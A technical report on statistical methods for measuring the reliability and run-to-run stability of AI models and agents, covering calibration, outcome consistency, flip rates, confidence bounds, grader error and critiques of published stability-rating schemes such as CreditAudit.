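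The predictability metrics use the agent's own confidence, which the researchers asked for after each task. For calibration, which compares that confidence with the actual results, the tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence and calculates

*P*(calibration) = 1 − Σ_b (*n_b*/*N*) |accuracy in bin *b* − mean confidence in bin *b*|,

where *n_b* is the number of answers in the bin and *N* is the total. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The Brier score reflects both properties:

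*P*(Brier) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σᵢ (*cᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²,

where *cᵢ* is the stated confidence and *yᵢ* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Two hypothetical agents each get 80 of 100 letters right. One reports 80% confidence on every letter, while the other reports 95% on the letters it gets right and 30% on those it gets wrong.

| | Always states 80% | States 95% or 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.90 |
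| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which letters a clerk should read. A clerk who reads only the letters on which the second agent has low confidence will catch every error. Rabanser and colleagues measure predictability with the Brier score alone, which ranks the agents sensibly in this case.

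Even the Brier score partly reflects accuracy. An agent that gives its true average accuracy *a* as its confidence on every task scores 1 − *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.84 at 80% accuracy and 0.95 at 95%. The second score is much better only because the agent is more accurate, since in both cases the stated confidence is the same for correct and incorrect answers.

Agents can base their confidence on a signal unrelated to success. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applied four of the Princeton metrics to five coding agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. The agents' confidence tracked the number of errors their tools had returned, but that number did not correlate with success.

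### Averages, and why safety stays out of them

The consistency score is the mean of the scores for outcomes, actions and cost, where the action score averages mix and order. The robustness score is the mean of the three ratios. The overall reliability score is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness.

Outcome consistency therefore makes up a ninth of the overall score. If models A and B matched on everything else, the gap between their outcome consistency scores, 1.00 and 0.36, would change the overall score by only 0.07. An insurer that cares whether the same letter gets the same decision should look at outcome consistency directly.

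Rabanser and colleagues keep safety separate. A language model reads the record of each task and looks for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount. It rates each violation as low, medium or high severity, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and the worst violation in a task counts. The safety score is

*S* = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity in those tasks).

They measure safety separately because safety failures are rare but can be very harmful. If an agent behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%, good scores on other measures would hide the problem. They therefore treat safety as a hard constraint that those scores cannot offset.

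This is a sound decision, but the safety score is an average. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4%. The tester should publish the number of violations at each severity level.

### Is outcome consistency independent of accuracy?

Outcome consistency partly depends on accuracy. If a model's mean accuracy is *a*, its outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2*a* − 1)², because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. A model reaches this lower limit when it has the same success rate on every task, as model B does.

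| Mean accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.96 |

A model with 95% accuracy scores at least 0.81 even if its failures are completely random. A tester who required a score of 0.8 for a "stable" label would give that label to every such model without learning anything about its stability.

The lowest possible consistency score also rises for weak models, since a model that nearly always fails is consistent too. In Princeton's table, an agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, and an agent with 50.3% accuracy scores 0.55. Given their accuracy, the weaker agent could not have scored below 0.44, while the other could have scored almost zero.

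Rabanser and colleagues discuss a related objection, that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept that a perfectly accurate model is automatically consistent, but reply that current models are far from perfect and that two equally accurate models can fail in different ways, as models A and B do. However, accuracy affects the score gradually, and at 95% accuracy the metric has lost four-fifths of its range.

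One remedy is to measure how far a model is above its own lower limit:

(*C* − (2*a* − 1)²) / (1 − (2*a* − 1)²).

Model A scores 1 and model B scores 0, and both would keep those scores at any accuracy between 0 and 100%. The two agents in Princeton's table score about 0.64 and 0.55, which removes much of the gap between them.

Stability across many runs can be measured with Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between people who label the same material. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg, 2026) used it to compare a model's labels over 30 repeated runs, and separately over paraphrased prompts.

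Alpha shows whether failures recur on the same tasks, but not how often a customer will get a different decision. If a model is right 99% of the time and fails at random, two runs differ on only about 2% of tasks, yet its alpha is 0. If a model never fails, its alpha is undefined because there is no expected disagreement to divide by.

*SEATauBench* (2026), which tests agents in Southeast Asian languages, instead divides pass^k by accuracy. The result is the chance that the remaining runs succeed, given that one did. For three runs, A scores 1.00 and B scores 0.64. This doesn't fully remove the effect of accuracy either, since a model with 95% accuracy cannot score below 0.90.

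### Changes that cancel out

The robustness ratio has a different weakness, which is that it misses changes that cancel out. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 tasks right. When the tasks are reworded, 20 of those go from right to wrong, and 20 others go from wrong to right. Accuracy is still 60%, so the ratio is 1. The flip rate, which counts changes in both directions, is 40%.

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) found that compressed models could match the accuracy of the originals even though many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. In *Learning Adaptive Deliberation Control for Reliable Recognition with Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), two AI systems each gave 500 answers on the MMBench benchmark. Each system got 50 answers right that the other got wrong, so their accuracy was the same even though 20% of the results differed.

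*Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares, September 2026) found the same pattern when only the order of the answer options changed. JEV, a commercial model, answered 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, each with its four options in four different orders. Accuracy varied by only 0.8 percentage points between the orders, so the robustness ratio would have been about 0.99 or higher, but the model changed its answer on 37.4% of the questions. On 1,273 biology questions, accuracy varied by 1.3 points and 10.6% of the answers changed.

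The audit also included a control that many such studies lack, in which the researchers sent the identical cybersecurity question four times. The answer changed on 9.2% of questions, which leaves about 28 percentage points of the change rate attributable to the order of the options.

The audit shows that accuracy can stay steady while a great many answers change. But it is poor evidence of how often a language model's answers would change, because JEV picks from a list of options in a single step and returns a probability for each, rather than writing text.

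*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) reports a similar comparison for three OpenAI language models. With gpt-6-luna, two calls gave different answers on 21.0% of questions when the options were in different orders, but also on 16.8% when the calls were identical. With gpt-6.1-sol, the figures were 1.6% and 1.7%, so changing the order had no visible effect.

The flip rate also depends on how many versions the tester compares. Across all four orders, gpt-6-luna changed its answer at least once on 34.2% of questions, compared with 21.0% for a pair of orders. These figures include switches from one wrong option to another, which a flip rate based on passes and failures would not count, so a tester has to state which kind of change counts.

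The flip rate is also not independent of accuracy, because any question whose answer changes must have received at least one wrong answer. Ok and colleagues show that with *K* orders and mean accuracy *A*, the flip rate cannot exceed *K*(1 − *A*). With four orders and 95% accuracy, it can be at most 20%. Across 41 openly available models and 12 benchmarks, the correlation between flip rate and accuracy was −0.95.

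Arithmetic doesn't explain all of that. On four-option tests where accuracy was too low for the limit to have any effect, the correlation was still −0.88. Answers tended to change on questions where the model gave its top two options similar probabilities. More accurate models do seem to change their answers less often, at least when the options change position.

### Stable and wrong

A model that replies "incomplete" to every claim letter would get perfect scores for outcome consistency, robustness and flip rate.

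Less extreme versions of this are common. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions, many of them from professional exams. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it or reordering the options, with three variants of each kind. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 60% came from cases where the model's answers were highly consistent. In 77.7% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant.

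About 60% of the errors occurred in highly consistent cases, but those cases made up about 90% of the total. The error rate was 5.8% in the consistent cases and 34% in the others. Low consistency is therefore quite a good warning sign, but high consistency doesn't guarantee that an answer is correct. A second model helps less than one might hope, because the two models shared about 3.5 times as many consistent errors as they would have if their errors were independent.

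Such errors also persist when the tester changes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) examined GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. In 28% of the cases, the model was confidently wrong for every tester. A minority of the questions seemed ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed as correct, so some of these errors may be due to flaws in the benchmark.

Scoring software can also make a model look reliably wrong when its answers are correct. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), the software marked 52 of 61 consistent results on hard tasks as wrong, but about 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a form it did not recognise. Results consistently marked wrong are therefore worth reading before anyone blames the model.

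Making a model more stable can also make it repeat its mistakes more consistently. Ok and colleagues combined each model's probabilities for one order of the options with those for the reverse order, which cut the number of flips considerably. Accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, but the share of questions that got the same wrong answer in every order rose by 6.2 percentage points. The flip rate alone would not have revealed this increase in consistent errors.

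### What to report together

For repeated runs, the most useful thing to publish is a simple count of how many tasks succeeded in none of the runs, how many in one, and so on. With five runs, 100 tasks and the invented models, it would look roughly like this:

| Successful runs out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, model A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Tasks, model B | 0 | 1 | 5 | 20 | 41 | 33 |

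A reader can estimate accuracy, outcome consistency, its lower limit and pass^k from those six numbers. The insurer can also see that A never solves 20 of the tasks, and can examine them. If the tester publishes only a summary, it should give outcome consistency next to accuracy, along with pass^k for a stated number of runs.

For each changed condition, four counts are enough to calculate accuracy with and without the change, the robustness ratio and the flip rate: the number of tasks that stayed right, stayed wrong, went from right to wrong and went from wrong to right. The tester should publish the same four counts for an unchanged rerun. If a task has more than two possible answers, it also helps to know how many tasks changed from one wrong answer to another.

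Which other measures matter most depends on how the deployer will use the model. Discrimination matters most if a clerk will read only the low-confidence cases, and calibration matters if the insurer sets a cut-off such as 90%. Variation in cost matters to whoever pays for the runs. Violations of safety rules need their own list, by severity, whatever the other scores are.

Some deployers will use agreement as a filter. For example, an insurer might automatically pay a claim when all five runs approve it. Zhang and colleagues recommend that anyone who filters this way report the error rate among the accepted answers, which was 5.8% in their experiment. The insurer can estimate its own error rate only by having people check a sample of the claims on which every run agreed.

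## How many tests does a claim of stability need?

Suppose the insurer tests its model on 50 letters and finds no failures. A failure is whatever the claim rules out, such as a wrong answer or two runs that disagree. The model's failure rate could still be above zero, because a model that fails on 2% of letters has about a 36% chance of handling 50 without a failure.

A confidence bound is a limit that the true failure rate is unlikely to exceed. If the true rate is *q* and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

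(1 − *q*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Tests, none of which failed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 400 | 0.75% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

If the model's true failure rate were above 5.8%, the insurer would have had less than a 1 in 20 chance of seeing 50 clean letters. At 10,000 letters a month, a 5.8% rate would still mean 580 failures. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same limits for all but the smallest samples. The last two rows match the earlier thresholds of 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy for agents working alone, and few test suites are nearly large enough to test for the second.

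A single failure matters a lot at these sizes. One failure in 400 tests raises the bound to 1.2%, and two raise it to 1.6%.

The formula also assumes that the insurer tested one model in one configuration and reported the result, whatever it was. Suppose it tries ten prompts, each on its own 50 letters, and every prompt has a true failure rate of 3%. There is a 91% chance that at least one prompt will have no failures, even though it is no better than the others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites a real case in which Meta privately tested 27 variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on models' answers, and published only the best score. The insurer can choose its prompt however it likes, as long as it then computes the bound from letters it hasn't used before.

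### Repeated runs are not new cases

If the insurer runs ten letters 40 times each and the model passes every run, the right upper bound on its failure rate is 25.9%, because the insurer has tested only ten letters. Using 400 tests in the formula would put the bound at 0.75%, which could be badly wrong for Model A from the earlier example. A always fails on the same fifth of letters, so its true failure rate is 20%. There is an 11% chance that ten random letters include none of those, in which case A passes all 400 runs.

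For model B, whose failures are random, all 400 runs would count. Most models are somewhere in between, and statisticians express this as an effective number of tests:

*n*(effective) = *mK* / (1 + (*K* − 1)*ρ*),

where *m* is the number of cases, *K* is the number of runs of each, and *ρ* is the correlation between two runs of the same case. It is 1 for model A and 0 for model B. With 100 letters, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the 500 runs are worth about 167 independent tests.

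A record with no failures can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because A and B look identical until something fails. The cautious choice is then to count letters rather than runs. When there are failures, the statistical model can account for the grouping, as *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) did by giving each prompt its own term.

This limits what even careful studies can show. Rabanser and colleagues had only 26 τ-bench tasks left after removing those with known errors. An agent that passed all five runs of every task could still fail at least once in five runs on up to 10.9% of similar tasks.

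### Few runs make a model look more stable

A small number of runs also biases the stability score. A task that the model passes half the time has a true outcome consistency of 0. If the tester runs it twice, the two results will agree half the time by chance, and the task will then score a perfect 1. Over many such tasks, the average score will be 0.5.

In general, the measured success rate varies around the true rate *p* with variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. Squaring turns this scatter into a higher score, so the measured consistency averages

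(2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*.

Model B's true score is 0.36. It would measure about 0.68 with two runs per task, 0.49 with five, 0.39 with 20 and 0.37 with 100. Adding tasks doesn't help, because the error depends only on the number of runs of each. Two models tested with different numbers of runs are therefore not comparable on this score, unless the tester corrects it:

*C*(corrected) = (*K* × *C*(measured) − 1) / (*K* − 1).

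For model B with five runs, this gives (5 × 0.488 − 1)/4, or 0.36.

The published Princeton metric makes no such correction. Rabanser and colleagues specify the "biased sample variance", and Princeton explains on its tracker that the score describes the runs observed rather than a hypothetical population. But a deployer wants to know about runs that haven't happened yet. The faulty first version of the metric did divide by *K* − 1, the standard adjustment for small samples. If the researchers had kept that divisor and changed only the other one to 0.25, the average score would have been free of the bias, although individual tasks could have scored below zero.

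The correction lowers the best outcome consistency in Princeton's table from 0.87 to 0.84. For the agent with 50.3% accuracy, it lowers outcome consistency from 0.55 to 0.44. The agents' ranking stays the same because every agent had five runs per task.

Pooling tasks is another way to learn more from a few runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) estimates how success rates are distributed across a whole benchmark instead of treating each task separately. With five runs per task, its estimates closely matched a reference based on 80. The method can also treat prompt templates as the samples, to estimate sensitivity to wording with few evaluations.

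### Running one prompt a hundred times

Some testers instead run each case many times. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrows the idea from electronics, where engineers use heat or vibration to make weak parts fail sooner. Here the stress is a higher temperature setting. The method sends the same prompt repeatedly, treats each response as an independent trial that either passes or fails, and uses the share of failures as the failure probability. Multiplying that probability by the expected number of queries gives a forecast of incidents. Broadwater acknowledges that responses may not be fully independent, for example because of server conditions, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

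A first experiment calibrated the method on Gemma 3N E4B, a small Google model. The model failed on 5.5% of responses at temperature 0, 6.8% at 0.7, and 7.6% at 1.0. Estimates settled after roughly 20 to 50 runs per prompt.

The main experiment tested four models on 90 prompts from AIR-BENCH, a safety benchmark built on risk categories from regulations and company policies. The shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. The deep test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had nearly equal safety scores in the shallow test, at 0.978 and 0.989. In the deep test at temperature 0, Gemma failed on 19.5% of responses and GPT-OSS-20B on 7.8%.

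Broadwater concludes that shallow testing hides differences in risk, but the number of runs can't explain the gap between the shallow and deep scores. A model that fails a prompt 20% of the time also fails on 20% of first runs, on average, so extra runs make the estimate more precise without raising it. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because the shallow test gave half credit to responses that neither refused a harmful request nor gave harmful content. Applying the same scoring to the deep results gives 0.876 for Gemma and 0.924 for GPT-OSS-20B, which is still much lower than the shallow scores, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

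Running each prompt many times helps find those that fail occasionally. A prompt with a 5% failure rate has an 86% chance of no failures in three runs, but only a 0.6% chance of none in 100. As expected, all four models had fewer prompts with no failures in the deep test.

Raising the temperature was an unreliable way to stress the models. Three of the models changed little between 0 and 0.8, and GPT-OSS-20B's failure rate fell from about 8% to 3%. A tester can't assume that a model that passes at a high temperature will be safer at a low one.

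### These questions, or questions like them?

A score's uncertainty depends on what the score measures. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two meanings of accuracy in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as AI 800-3. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the exact questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy is performance on the wider class of similar questions they could have been drawn from.

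The difference is easy to see with models A and B, each tested on 100 letters with five runs per letter. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For generalized accuracy, it is

√[(variance between letters + variance within letters / *K*) / *m*].

For benchmark accuracy, the variance between letters doesn't count because the letters are fixed. Both models have a total variance of 0.16 per run, but all of A's is between letters and all of B's is within them.

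| Standard error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on these 100 letters | 0 points | 1.8 points |
| Accuracy on letters like these | 4.0 points | 1.8 points |

Even if testers knew A's score on the 100 letters exactly, their estimate of its score on next month's letters could be off by eight points, because a 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way. The insurer needs to know A's generalized accuracy, because it will never receive the same 100 letters again.

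Keller and colleagues estimate the two parts with a generalized linear mixed model. In its simplest form, they assume that the log-odds of a correct answer equal the language model's ability plus a term for the question, and that the question terms follow a bell curve. The width of the curve shows how much questions differ. They applied the method to 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite.

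The models averaged about 83% on two groups of BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about judging whether arguments are logically valid. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, results on the table questions varied less between runs but more between questions than results on the logic questions. So the models behaved more like A on the tables and more like B on the logic, but the average score did not show this difference.

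Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A buyer who picked the higher scorer might have chosen one that happened to suit the benchmark's questions. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averaging did, but it needs more assumptions, some of which testers can check against the data.

On GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. An insurer that tests mostly on letters its clerks consider difficult may therefore miss the ones that are difficult for the model. Random sampling from real letters is safer, and it also makes the phrase "letters like these" meaningful.

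### More cases, more conditions or more runs?

The same arithmetic can guide spending. Messing adds prompt wording to the sources of variance. In simplified form, with *N* cases, *V* wordings and *R* runs of every combination, the squared standard error of average accuracy is

*σ*²(case)/*N* + *σ*²(wording)/*V* + *σ*²(case × wording)/(*NV*) + *σ*²(run)/(*NVR*).

The third term covers wordings that help on some cases and hurt on others. Increasing any one count, such as the number of cases or wordings, shrinks only the terms that contain it.

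Suppose a small pilot gives the insurer variances of 0.10, 0.001, 0.02 and 0.04 for the four terms. It can afford 2,000 runs.

| Letters | Wordings | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 3.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1 | 1 | 3.3 points |
| 200 | 10 | 1 | 2.5 points |
| 500 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 points |

The first row is the design from the start of the report, and it is the worst of the four. Repeating each combination five times barely helped, because run-to-run variance was already small after averaging. The design in the second row varies only the letters and is nearly as bad, because its result depends on one wording. These figures assume that adding a letter takes no more work than a rerun. If an expert has to work out the right answer for each new letter, reruns become more attractive.

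Messing found a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Running each question three times wasted two-thirds of the budget. Spending first on more questions and then on more wordings halved the error at the same cost. A pilot of 30 cases, each worded two ways and each wording run three times, was enough to identify the largest source of variance. It took 180 calls and cost less than a dollar.

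Adding test cases can't make up for testing under too few conditions. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed agent results from 22 benchmarks to see which rankings would hold up under new tests. They measured the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model with a particular harness, scored 0.94 to 0.99. Rankings of the models alone scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because most benchmarks included only two or three harnesses. Even an infinite number of tasks would have raised the figure for models by no more than about 0.10. The insurer can ignore this problem if it tests the system it will use, but not if it wants to know which model is better in general.

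All of this concerns average accuracy. A claim about run-to-run stability needs at least two runs per case, since a single run cannot show variation. A few letters may also need many more runs, such as those where a wrong payment would be very large. To have a 95% chance of catching a failure that occurs in 5% of runs, the insurer needs to run each of these letters 59 times.

### When the grader makes mistakes

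Large tests often rely on another language model to grade the answers, and its errors become part of the result. If the true failure rate is *q*, and the grader catches a share *s* of real failures but wrongly fails a share *f* of good answers, the measured rate will be

*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

If the true failure rate is 1%, a grader that catches 90% of failures and wrongly fails 2% of good answers will report a rate of about 2.9%. More than two-thirds of the reported failures will be false, and more tests will only bring the estimate closer to 2.9%. If people check enough answers to estimate *s* and *f*, the tester can solve the equation for *q*, but the uncertainty in those estimates carries over to *q*.

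Random grading errors make a stable model look unstable. If a model answers correctly every time and the grader marks 2% of answers wrong at random, two runs will seem to disagree on about 4% of questions. Grading the same saved answers twice shows how much of the disagreement comes from the grader. A grader that makes the same mistake every time adds no instability, so grading twice won't reveal the mistake.

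Graders can disagree a lot when the standard is vague. Messing had three models judge 141 responses for safety, using five wordings of the grading prompt, three temperatures and eight repeats. Disagreement between graders about particular responses accounted for 44% of the variance, compared with 4% for the prompt's wording. Compared with a single pass, using three graders and three wordings without repeats took nine times as many gradings and cut the standard error by 49%. The full set of wordings and repeats took 120 times as many and cut the error by only another 3%.

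Averaging several graders doesn't remove a bias they share, and graders with the same bias can agree perfectly and all be wrong. Stanford's textbook chapter *Reliability* gives the example of position bias, where a grader favours an answer because of where it appears.

The definition of failure can matter as much as the grader. In Broadwater's experiment, GPT-4o-mini labelled every response and was instructed to count an ethical or academic reply to a harmful request as a failure unless the reply explicitly refused. When only harmful content counted as failure, Gemma failed 4.3 times as often as GPT-OSS-20B. Adding non-refusals raised the ratio to 11.4, and adding gibberish lowered it to 2.5. Anyone comparing two failure rates needs to know which kinds of response the tester counted as failures.

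People should check a random sample of the answers the grader passed, as well as those it failed, because any failures it missed are among the passes. If nothing else is known about how many failures the grader misses, only the human-checked answers count towards the bound on the failure rate. Suppose the grader passes all 400 letters and a clerk confirms a random 50 of them. The insurer can then claim a failure rate below 5.8%, but not the rate below 0.75% that it could claim if the clerk had confirmed all 400.

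## How have models been sorted into stability classes, and do the classes hold up?

Three schemes from 2026 set the boundaries between stability classes in different ways. CreditAudit ranks models against each other, a scheme for medical summaries uses fixed limits, and a third compares each model with its own score on unaltered problems.

### Grades by quartile

CreditAudit, from February 2026, borrows its labels from bond ratings. It tested 13 models on the same multiple-choice questions from GPQA, TruthfulQA (which tests whether models give truthful answers) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). Each model answered under ten system prompts that differed in ordinary ways, such as asking for the option letter alone or telling the model to be cautious. Every published benchmark score is a whole percentage, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark, or 300 in all.

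For each of ten prompts, the designers averaged a model's three benchmark scores. The model's grade depends on the standard deviation of those ten averages. The most stable quarter of the models gets AAA, and the next three quarters get AA, A and BBB. The cut-offs fell at 1.30, 1.57 and 2.04 percentage points, so the standard deviations of an AAA model and a BBB model can differ by as little as 0.74 points, or about two questions in 300.

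Because the cut-offs are quartiles, some models will always get AAA and some will always get BBB, however stable the whole group is. If all 13 spreads were a tenth of their actual size, the grades would be the same. A grade also depends on which other models are in the group. The first cut-off is the spread of the fourth most stable model, Qwen3-32B. If a 14th model joined with a spread of 0.5, that cut-off would drop to about 1.26, and Qwen3-32B would fall to AA even though its own spread hadn't changed. Adding two very unstable models would raise Llama 3 8B from BBB to A.

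The advice that comes with the grades can also mislead. For agents and high-stakes uses, CreditAudit recommends choosing a low spread first and then the best score within that grade. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite averaged 67.27 with a spread of 2.63, so it got BBB. Qwen3-32B averaged 59.13 with a spread of 1.30 and got AAA. A buyer following this advice would choose Qwen3-32B, but Flash-Lite did better under all ten prompts. Flash-Lite's worst overall score was 63.33, and Qwen3-32B's best was 61.00.

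Flash-Lite does have a problem, but the grade doesn't identify it. On MMLU-Pro, it scored between 71 and 77 under eight of the prompts, and 51 and 45 under the other two. Those two prompts produced its two best scores on TruthfulQA, so the average shows only part of the drop. A deployer could avoid those two prompts.

The fault may lie with the scoring software rather than the model. CreditAudit uses software to extract the chosen option from each reply, and its designers argue that this stops the evaluator from causing fluctuations. But software with fixed rules can still consistently misread the replies to one particular prompt. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) asked five small models to reason before answering science questions, while the scoring software read only the first character of each reply. Measured accuracy fell by 72% to 88%. When they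 rescored the same replies with software that looked for the final answer, they recovered 94% of the loss on average. Someone would have to read Flash-Lite's replies to the two bad prompts to see whether something similar happened there.

### Could ordinary run noise produce the cut-offs?

CreditAudit's table of raw results gives each model ten scores, one per prompt. The spread therefore combines the effect of the prompt with the random variation that would occur even if the prompt stayed the same. Model B from the earlier example solves every task with probability 0.8 whatever the prompt. On 300 questions, its spread would be about 2.3 points, so it would get a BBB for prompt sensitivity even though the prompt has no effect on it.

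The likely size of this noise follows from the standard error on a fixed set of questions, which Wang (2025) sets out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. With one run of each pass/fail question, it is

spread from noise = √(*d* / 2*N*),

where *d* is the share of questions whose result changes between two identical runs, and *N* is the number of questions.

| Results that change between identical runs | Spread from noise alone, 300 questions |
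|---|---|
| 2% | 0.58 points |
| 5% | 0.91 points |
| 10% | 1.29 points |
| 15% | 1.58 points |
| 25% | 2.04 points |

The last three rows almost exactly match CreditAudit's cut-offs. Noise alone could produce all three values if the models near those cut-offs changed 10%, 15% and 25% of their results, respectively, between identical runs.

Such rates are rather high for short questions. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that 0.2% to 4.9% of results changed when models answered the same question again with random sampling turned off. At a temperature of 0.7, 6.6% of results changed for one small Qwen model on TruthfulQA. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.10 to 0.58 points over five repeats of a whole question set.

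Other tasks are much noisier. In *WatchPoint* (2026), where models built web software at temperature zero, 11.5% of one model's results and 12.7% of another's changed between identical runs. In *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), GPT-5.1 answered 200 questions in each of four runs with the help of a chemistry simulator. Its score had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, and it got 59% of the questions right in some runs and wrong in others.

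Noise can also distort the measured effect of a system prompt. *Scientific Agents* (2026) compared a profession-specific system prompt with a baseline three times on 280 questions. The prompt appeared to add 1.8 points in one run, nothing in another and 0.4 in the third. The difference between the first two results is more than twice the gap between CreditAudit's AAA and BBB cut-offs.

Noise probably accounts for some but not all of the spread in CreditAudit. Faghih and colleagues compared the effects of repetition and rewording, though they reworded questions rather than system prompts. Rewording changed more results than repetition did in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. Flash-Lite's drop to 45 on MMLU-Pro is also far too large for noise to explain. Without reruns, CreditAudit can give only an upper bound on the effect of prompts. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity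 to wording, describes its own figure for prompts as an upper bound for this reason.

CreditAudit checked whether any prompt made the questions harder for all the models and found no strong shift. This rules out one alternative explanation, but the check wouldn't detect noise, which affects each model separately.

Ten prompts also give only a rough estimate of a spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.69 to 1.83 times the measured value. Qwen3-32B's interval is 0.9 to 2.4 points, which includes values from all four grades. Only one of the 13 models, Seed-1.6-Flash (spread 0.63), has an interval within a single grade.

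If all 13 models had the same true spread of 1.63 points, chance differences between their measured spreads would put the cut-offs at about 1.32, 1.57 and 1.83, not far from where they actually fell. The two lowest spreads, 0.63 and 0.72, are too low for chance to be a good explanation, so those two models probably are unusually stable. The evidence for the boundaries between the other grades is much weaker.

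### Four classes from one heart attack

Laxman (2026), in *Stochastic Incompleteness*, sorted models into stability classes using fixed cut-offs. Laxman, a doctor in India, took eight models through the same 30-turn conversation about a patient with a severe heart attack, 50 times each. At the last turn, the model had to summarise the case. Accuracy was the average share of 16 critical facts that appeared in the summary.

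The measure of predictability is a variance ratio. Software converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, and then measures how alike the replies from different trials are. The ratio is

variance ratio = variance of similarity with the conversation / variance of similarity without it.

Laxman counts a ratio below 1.2 as convergent, 1.2 to 2.0 as moderate and anything higher as divergent. The cut-off for accuracy is 70%.

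| Class | Models | Accuracy | Variance ratio | Laxman's advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDEAL | DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2, Ministral 14B, Mistral Small 24B | 83–92% | 0.48–1.02 | Deploy |
| RICH | Qwen3 235B | 95% | 1.45 | Investigate |
| EMPTY | Gemini Flash | 16% | 0.60 | Fix the safety filters |
| DIVERGENT | Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick | 47–55% | 2.64–7.46 | Do not deploy |

Fixed cut-offs solve the main problem with quartiles, because every model could in principle be IDEAL and adding a new model can't change another model's class. The EMPTY class is also useful. Gemini Flash was very consistent because its safety filters repeatedly made it refuse, and it would have been rated highly if judged on stability alone.

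The most important result is that Llama 4 Scout often omitted the patient's blocked left anterior descending artery, one of the main arteries supplying the heart. Scout identified the blockage when asked about it directly, but mentioned it in only 11 of its 50 summaries (22%). The 95% interval for repeats of this conversation is about 12% to 36%. Laxman found no false statements in any of the 100 summaries by the two Llama models, so a doctor who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong and would have a much harder time noticing that the blockage was missing.

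Laxman calls this stochastic incompleteness, meaning that the model leaves out different facts on different runs. The term only partly fits this fact. Scout left it out of nearly four in five summaries, so the omission was closer to consistent than random. Counting how many summaries contain each fact is enough to discover the omission, without a variance ratio, and the count is easier for a doctor to use.

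The variance ratio is a doubtful measure of stability. Suppose one model's variance is 0.01 without the conversation and 0.03 with it, while another's is 0.10 both times. The first has a ratio of 3 and is classed as divergent. The second has a ratio of 1 and is classed as convergent, although its variance with the conversation is more than three times as large. The ratio also uses the variance of the similarity scores rather than their average, so a model whose summaries all differed from each other to the same degree, however large, would have a variance of zero.

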